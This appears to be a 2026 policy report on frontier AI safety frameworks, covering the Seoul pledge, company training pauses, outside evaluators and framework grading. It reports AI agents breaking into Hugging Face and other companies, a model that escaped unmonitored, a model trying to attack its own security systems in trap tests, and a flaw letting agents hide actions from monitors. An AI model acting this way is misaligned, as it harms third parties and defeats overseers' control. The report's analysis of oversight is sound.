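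On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what scores would have been too low for release, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

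OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later and described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for people who defend computer systems. This restriction suits a threshold commitment because it lets most customers use a dangerous model without the ability that makes it dangerous. But it depends on refusals and filters that attackers will try to defeat.

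OpenAI never stopped work on Astra altogether. It delayed parts of the project, paused certain training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company could defend this by pointing out that it had only a possible Critical model before September. But it chose when to make the designation, and did so once it considered the safeguards ready. By then it had also restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. The rule that called for a halt therefore never applied to the company while its safeguards were, by its own account, inadequate.

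### Stops after incidents

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is harder to classify. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this attack and the early evidence on Astra, which had played no part in the attack. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). In September, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems.

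OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the general policy as taking action "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This leaves the company even more discretion than its written framework did.

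The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in matching controls to a model's expected abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company then required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so it was revising its rules on dangerous models in the same weeks that it was applying them to Astra.

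In mid-August, Anthropic announced that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause had probably begun before the mid-August announcement. It does not contradict that announcement, since a company can stop training when its policy doesn't require it to, but it means that Anthropic's policy did not cause the pause.

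OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, after the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Paragraph IV would not have required anyone to verify them, since it lets the company make that assessment.

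GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table whose release OpenAI held back without a later date. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. A capability threshold doesn't capture this problem well, because two models may be equally good at breaking into computers while only one does so without permission. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for safeguards against a model that pursued its own aims, but it treated the tendency to undermine safeguards only as a research category, with no rule requiring a halt.

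Stops of this kind also depend on a company noticing an incident and being willing to discuss it. According to KTVU, it was only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal that Google acknowledged, in September, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A threshold in principle lets a company act before anyone gets hurt, but most of the stops in 2026 came after a model had done something its developer hadn't authorised.

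### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The company had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted at least six more weeks to achieve them. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computers that would better protect its weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

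This delay is close to what ARC Evals had in mind in 2023, because security came before training and no disaster had forced the decision. It also counts against the view that a company in a close race would lose too much by stopping, though six weeks is short enough to fit within the kind of lead Amodei described. But Anthropic had only recently chosen the standard it was waiting to meet, so outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a threshold or held the company to it. The announcement also included no test for extending the delay if the work went badly.

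Anthropic may soon write down a more general rule. In a 19 October roadmap, it planned a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thought that rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be supplemented with rules on the pace of research. Amodei also wants the law to hold back any model that passes a set level of ability until its developer has improved safety and security to match, Ortutay reports. Such a law could restore much of the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, and would also bind its competitors.

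## Reporting to outsiders and changing the rules

METR's 2023 proposal for responsible scaling policies listed accountability as the last of five components. The UK government's practice paper and the Seoul pledge also cover accountability, but the three texts differ on who should be able to check what.

| | METR's proposal | UK practice paper | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | A way to make sure that the developer keeps its commitments | Board approval of the policy, and named people who answer for key decisions | Governance under continuous review, with clear roles and enough resources |
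| Outside checks | Outsiders can verify compliance, or notice a breach, and criticise the policy | Outside verification, for example through independent audits | An explanation of "how, if at all" outsiders take part |
| Notice to governments | Only if the developer keeps scaling because competitors won't stop | When a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment | More detail than the public gets, "as appropriate" |
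| Changes to the policy | Neither rushed nor opaque | Periodic refinement of thresholds | Public updates that give reasons |

The UK government made the most detailed suggestions about reporting. A company would tell officials that a model had met a threshold and which safeguards it planned. After adding the safeguards and assessing the remaining risk, it would report again before deployment, so officials would hear about a dangerous model while they could still object. The government also suggested that companies justify some training runs to officials before starting them, and report near misses as well as incidents.

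Paragraphs VI to VIII of the pledge announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments are looser. Under paragraph VI, companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign people and resources to the work. They don't promise to seek board approval or to make any particular person accountable for a decision.

Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the earlier commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Some exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a filter works would help people get past it. But each company weighs the public benefit against its own secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so fairly without seeing what it withheld. Under the same paragraph, companies should share more with trusted actors, including their home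 governments, but only "as appropriate".

Paragraph VIII comes closest to METR's proposal. In it, companies pledge to explain what part governments, civil society, academics and the public play in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the company's framework, and whether the company follows it. The pledge requires only this disclosure, so a company that lets no outsiders check could comply by saying so. METR had wanted outsiders to be able to find out whether a developer was keeping its promises.

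The pledge appoints nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for companies that break it. Companies "demonstrate" that they have kept it by publishing a safety framework, which mostly describes what they plan to do.

### Revising a policy

Under the preamble to the pledge, companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. Companies must explain any change, and their reasons for it, in public updates.

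METR wanted changes to be neither rushed nor opaque, but the preamble addresses only opacity. A company can revise its policy the day before a launch, without warning or outside approval, as long as it publishes its reasons. The same duty applies whether it rewords a definition or drops a central promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026. It is also unclear whether "approaches" covers dropping a promise or only finding a different way to keep it.

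An earlier change by Anthropic shows that a company may be able to change its rules with little notice. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. The promise included "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not contain those tests.

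An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had revised it in October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit. The levels now referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define each level in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the thresholds were high-level and lacked detailed tests.

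Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its web page of past versions, but the page's main list of major changes didn't mention that this promise had been removed. Obsolete added the PDF to its article only after publication, so even a reporter looking into the change had apparently missed it or overlooked its importance.

This probably satisfies the preamble, which doesn't specify how visible an update must be. The revision wasn't rushed either, as it came seven months before Opus 4's release. But because of the change, when Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, outsiders could compare that claim only with general thresholds, not with published tests that the model should have passed.

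### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. They objected to how Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that spring. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their open letter to the company's chief executive, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories. The dates below come from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* and from TIME, which saw the letter before publication.

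| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 3 April | Said that it had run safety tests, but had published no report because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Did not answer a journalist's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model |
| 16 April | Published a short "model card", the usual name for a safety report, without mentioning outside testers |
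| 28 April | Added 17 pages of test results and mentioned outside testers, but did not name them |
| 29 August | Told TIME that the institute had received the model, but only after its release |

(The AI Security Institute is the new name of the UK's AI Safety Institute.)

Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul pledge, and that the institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models. It told TIME that these other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

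The late report is the weaker part of the complaint. Under paragraph I, companies assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. Paragraph VII sets no deadline for informing the public. The preamble commits companies to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations, but doesn't specify when. The parliamentarians also exaggerated slightly when they wrote that the model card appeared a month after the release. It appeared after 22 days, although the detailed results took 34. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. The missing report was harder to reconcile with Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics also accused Google of breaking that promise.

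Paragraph VIII is a stronger basis for the complaint. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments took part in assessing its models. For five months it didn't say whether the UK institute had tested this one, even when a journalist asked. Google could have argued that paragraph VIII requires only a general explanation, not one for each model. Instead, it gave much of the missing explanation to a magazine after the parliamentarians complained.

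That explanation also showed that the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March. This still doesn't clearly breach the pledge, because under it, companies need to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

The dispute was also about whether Google had deployed the model in March. The company described an experimental release as a limited one to collect feedback, but within days it had offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users. The pledge doesn't define deployment. PauseAI UK's signatories wanted Google to accept that a publicly accessible model is deployed. They also asked it to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model, with dates.

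Other signatories of the pledge had also reported late or not at all. According to TIME, OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days late, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, adds that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The pledge applies only to frontier models, so a company that classifies a model as non-frontier exempts itself from reporting on it.

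Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Under the pledge, the parliamentarians could complain only to the company.

### Tests on the companies' terms

Outsiders test models, usually under agreements that the developer can refuse or limit, and the conditions of a test can matter as much as whether it took place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers, which is the kind of explanation that paragraph VIII requires.

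In April 2026 the UK institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had then fixed a problem, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The institute's work therefore didn't establish whether the safeguards on the released model were good enough. Two months later, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

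Even so, some companies have let outsiders criticise them. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. This is close to the third-party critique METR wanted in 2023, although outsiders could challenge Anthropic's reasoning more easily than its underlying data.

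METR got further with a pilot study in 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished evidence. METR studied whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. The companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

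On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

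Two unnamed people told Reuters that, in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, but acknowledged that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

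The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They had some reason to worry about leaks, since METR had disclosed two security incidents of its own in August. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in one incident stole a key for using public models, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. But a secret about how a company trains a model may also be the best evidence of how dangerous the model is.

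Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, fulfils much of what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

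Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to everyone. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at an intermediate level will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or negotiate what the examiner may publish.

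Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of it, yet the first one it named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no evaluator should do other significant business with the company it evaluates. In 2023, the UK government had suggested minimising such conflicts of interest.

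OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and thezvi sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
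| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

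These terms give much less access than an employee has. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its White House commitments, and thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

Apollo does have some protection. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned only from talking to staff, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

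None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a more basic gap that thezvi also points out. They will study its models, tests and monitoring, and may well find dangers the company has missed. But METR had wanted outsiders to check compliance too, and paragraph VIII covers a company's adherence to its framework separately from the risks of its models. Anthropic's agreement comes closer, because METR can publish findings on the company's practices.

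Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer information their company wants to keep private.

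Even with better access, evaluators would still have an enormous amount to read. The three outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

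## Whether the signatories published what they promised

Outsiders can't observe most of what the Seoul pledge requires of companies, but anyone can check whether a signatory has published a safety framework. The companies had until the next AI summit, in Paris, to publish one. To keep this promise in full, a company's framework had to be published by that deadline and cover what paragraphs I to VIII require. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Of these, at most ten had a finished text by the summit, and only six covered both kinds of stop in paragraph IV.

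### Who published, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published safety policies. Of the twelve that have, ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined the pledge after Seoul.

The signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Progress was slow at first. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks and thirteen signatories still without one, and thirteen had also lacked one at the Seoul summit. The fourth company with a framework was presumably Magic, which had not yet signed the pledge.

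Several companies then published just before the deadline. A copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February. Google DeepMind issued its second version the same month. Naver, G42, Cohere and Amazon had published by mid-April, because they appear in an edition of METR's list that still includes the OpenAI framework that was replaced on 15 April. So between five and nine of the original sixteen had a finished framework in time.

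xAI is the borderline case, since that edition of the list shows only a draft. The company released its final version in August 2025, six months late. The draft had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released its model Grok 4, whose scores on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Whatever the company's reasons, the final text no longer contained the limits that its own model had passed.

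The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found nine days after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the promise. Meta had published its framework by then, so the group was evidently judging what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed.

### The missing signatories

Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from METR's twelve: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Two later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, are also missing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that failed to publish, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues name only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung.

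IBM and Samsung have both published something, which may explain the different counts. IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI, but METR does not regard this as a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other product rather than in a data centre. Such models are usually much smaller than frontier models, so the framework probably does not cover the dangers that the pledge addresses.

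Mistral and Zhipu.ai have made related promises elsewhere. Mistral and IBM signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code's safety provisions must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have written one for officials, but that would not meet a promise to publish it.

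Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, signed Chinese industry commitments on AI safety. These call for companies to assess how people might abuse advanced AI in high-risk situations, but they are shared principles and don't describe what Z.ai itself will do. The company's chief executive also signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Given that, it is odd that Z.ai has not published its own, much less demanding, conditions for stopping.

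Neither company had published a framework by 3 June 2026, the cutoff for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index does not cover the other six, so one of them may have published since METR's review in December 2025.

### What the published frameworks contain

METR's review sorts the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements: capability thresholds, the two kinds of stop, security for model weights, safeguards for deployment, methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. These cover much of the same ground as the eight Seoul paragraphs but don't match them exactly.

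| Company | Capability thresholds | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 4 |

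Nine of the frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have a condition for halting deployment, and eight have one for halting development. Paragraph IV covers both kinds of halt, but only six frameworks have conditions for both. Amazon, xAI and Naver cover only deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA cover only development.

A company that promises only to halt deployment could keep a dangerous model on its own computers and train a stronger one, while a promise only to halt development would let it go on selling the model it already has.

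Cohere's framework has neither condition and no capability thresholds. It concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Cohere said it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because research on whether such abilities would arise and cause harm was too immature. Paragraph II requires thresholds, so the framework does not meet it, though Cohere's position is a legitimate one to argue. METR still counts Cohere among the publishers and leaves out IBM, so the count of twelve depends partly on a judgement about which documents qualify.

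METR checked only whether each element was present, so it counted OpenAI as having both halting conditions even though the company's April 2025 framework allowed looser requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system. The review also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Those are four of the six companies in the table's first row, and the institute did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft. If only firm promises that hold whatever competitors do are counted, at most those two signatories still have texts that match paragraph IV, and their texts would need to be checked for changes.

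Companies have also revised other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April 2026. Anthropic now has two documents, its responsible scaling policy and a separate compliance framework for regulators. The institute found that the scaling policy's thresholds leave out cyberattacks, which the compliance framework covers. Someone who read only the scaling policy, the better-known of the two, would think Anthropic had no threshold for one of the most pressing dangers.

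### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve frameworks. One of the group, Siméon Campos, argued in 2023 that RSPs were a poor form of risk management. The group's scoring criteria follow a framework he later helped write, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

They used 65 criteria in four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

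- Risk identification covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for new ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and what measurements would oblige it to act.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and whether the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company tells outsiders.

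On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent, for an exemplary treatment. A partial treatment with few details got 25 percent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

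Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42 got 24 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon and Microsoft 18 each, NVIDIA and xAI 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent.

These percentages rate the companies' frameworks, not how safe the companies are. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. To see what AI companies could already manage, they combined the best score any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion into a single hypothetical framework. It would score 54 percent, three times the median, and contain only promises that at least one company had already made.

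This composite and the median differed most on governance, scoring 75 percent and 20 percent respectively. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, so it evidently applied a much lower standard than SaferAI did. A company could improve its governance score by appointing people and giving them authority, without any scientific advance.

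Risk analysis and evaluation scored lower, at 39 percent even in the composite. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Defining acceptable risk is the part of a framework closest to the main promise at Seoul, which was to set out when a risk becomes intolerable. No company scored above 10 percent on having a process for finding kinds of danger it had not already listed.

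The ranking warrants some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 came third, mainly because it scored 38 percent for governance. On the average of the other three groups, it would have come fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally include more of what SaferAI looks for, so G42's place need not reflect favouritism.

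The scores also describe frameworks as they stood in 2025. SaferAI has updated its ratings since then, most recently in July 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute judges companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from how models behave in safety tests to how companies treat whistleblowers. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

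One of the six areas is the quality of safety frameworks. For this area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence, but its own experts did the grading. The two assessments are therefore not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

| Signatory | SaferAI's score for the framework, 2025 | Institute's grade for frameworks, 2026 | Institute's overall grade, 2026 |
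|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

(The institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in one place and C+ in another, for the same average of 2.28.)

The experts criticised the published frameworks mostly for leaving it unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, and they found that Meta's framework gave the board no power over deployment. They rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but one thought the company's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

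Publishing a weak framework apparently did little to raise xAI's grade. Z.ai, which had published no framework, got a D−, only one step lower, because the experts gave it some credit for having a safety team and for the promises it had signed. Alibaba also got a D−, though it has no framework and never joined the Seoul pledge.

The institute also recorded how far each company had put its framework into practice. It listed Anthropic and Meta as having carried out most of theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into practice two years after Seoul. Much of this rests on what the companies told the institute, which could not verify their claims independently.

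### Why the graders disagree

SaferAI rated Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute rated Google DeepMind higher. A third project, the website AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what the frameworks promise, whereas the other two projects also considered safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework described more precisely how harm might occur and how the company would monitor a released model, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

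That explanation is plausible, but the two companies were also less than one percentage point apart in SaferAI's ranking before rounding, so a slightly different reading of a few passages could have reversed their order. The larger gaps in the other two rankings probably reflect real differences in what the companies do outside their frameworks.

The disagreement about xAI is harder to explain this way because it concerns the framework itself. METR counted xAI among the companies with capability thresholds and a condition for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the same month, credited the company with numerical thresholds but found that it had not specified what would happen when a model breached them. In 2026 the institute's experts called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR accepted a sentence about halting deployment, while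 the institute's experts wanted a procedure for getting from a test result to a decision.

Microsoft's framework contains all nine of METR's elements, but SaferAI gave it only 18 percent. The results also depend on what is being assessed, because a company can mention a subject without giving enough detail for outsiders to predict what it would do.

Some reviewers, including the UK's AI Safety Institute and METR, described the common elements of company frameworks without grading them. This avoids arguments about weights and rankings, but it leaves readers to decide whether a given promise is adequate.

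### Does publication reward paperwork?

A framework can satisfy every paragraph of the pledge and still allow a company to release a dangerous model. For example, a company could set its only threshold for biological weapons at a model that can design and build a new pathogen without human help. It could address all eight paragraphs by testing every model against this threshold, describing how it would choose safeguards, promising to stop if they fail, assigning staff, and explaining that no outsiders take part. But it could also release a model that teaches novices to make known pathogens, because that model is below the threshold.

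Stelling and colleagues, who graded the companies, concede that a company could score well for having thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for hiring auditors who lacked expertise or independence. They assessed whether promises were present, and would have needed internal documents to assess whether the processes worked. A careful company that publishes little could therefore score below a careless one with a well-written policy.

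The problem has arisen in practice. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive but considered its threshold for adding safeguards too high.

The main reply is that outsiders can find such weaknesses only if the company has published something. METR lists the frameworks without endorsing them, and says in *Published company policies* that it hopes access to them will encourage "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". Anyone could see that Meta had set a high trigger because Meta had published it. Nobody can make the same criticism of Mistral, but its silence is not evidence that its thresholds are better. Comparison also makes it harder for a company to call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it.

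xAI's draft supports this reply, but also shows its limits. Because xAI had published the draft, outsiders could see that Grok 4 exceeded its thresholds and that the company later removed them. But xAI was open to this criticism only because it had given exact figures. A company that had promised to act "as appropriate" would have had nothing to remove. If critics mainly catch companies that make precise promises, other companies will learn to make vague ones.

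It is also unclear whether criticism leads companies to improve their frameworks. SaferAI's earlier ratings, quoted in a press report on Longterm Wiki, gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. No score had risen by the time of the 2025 study, and three had fallen by one or two points. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth in the institute's 2026 index after publishing a fuller framework. But the institute noted that Meta and four other companies had published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so they may have been responding to lawmakers more than to their critics.

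## What governments promised about thresholds, and the laws that followed

The day after sixteen companies pledged at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union announced a plan to work on thresholds too. The declarations from the next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, contain no proposed thresholds. Meanwhile, the EU and some American states wrote thresholds into their rules for large AI developers but let each developer choose its own.

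### What the ministers agreed

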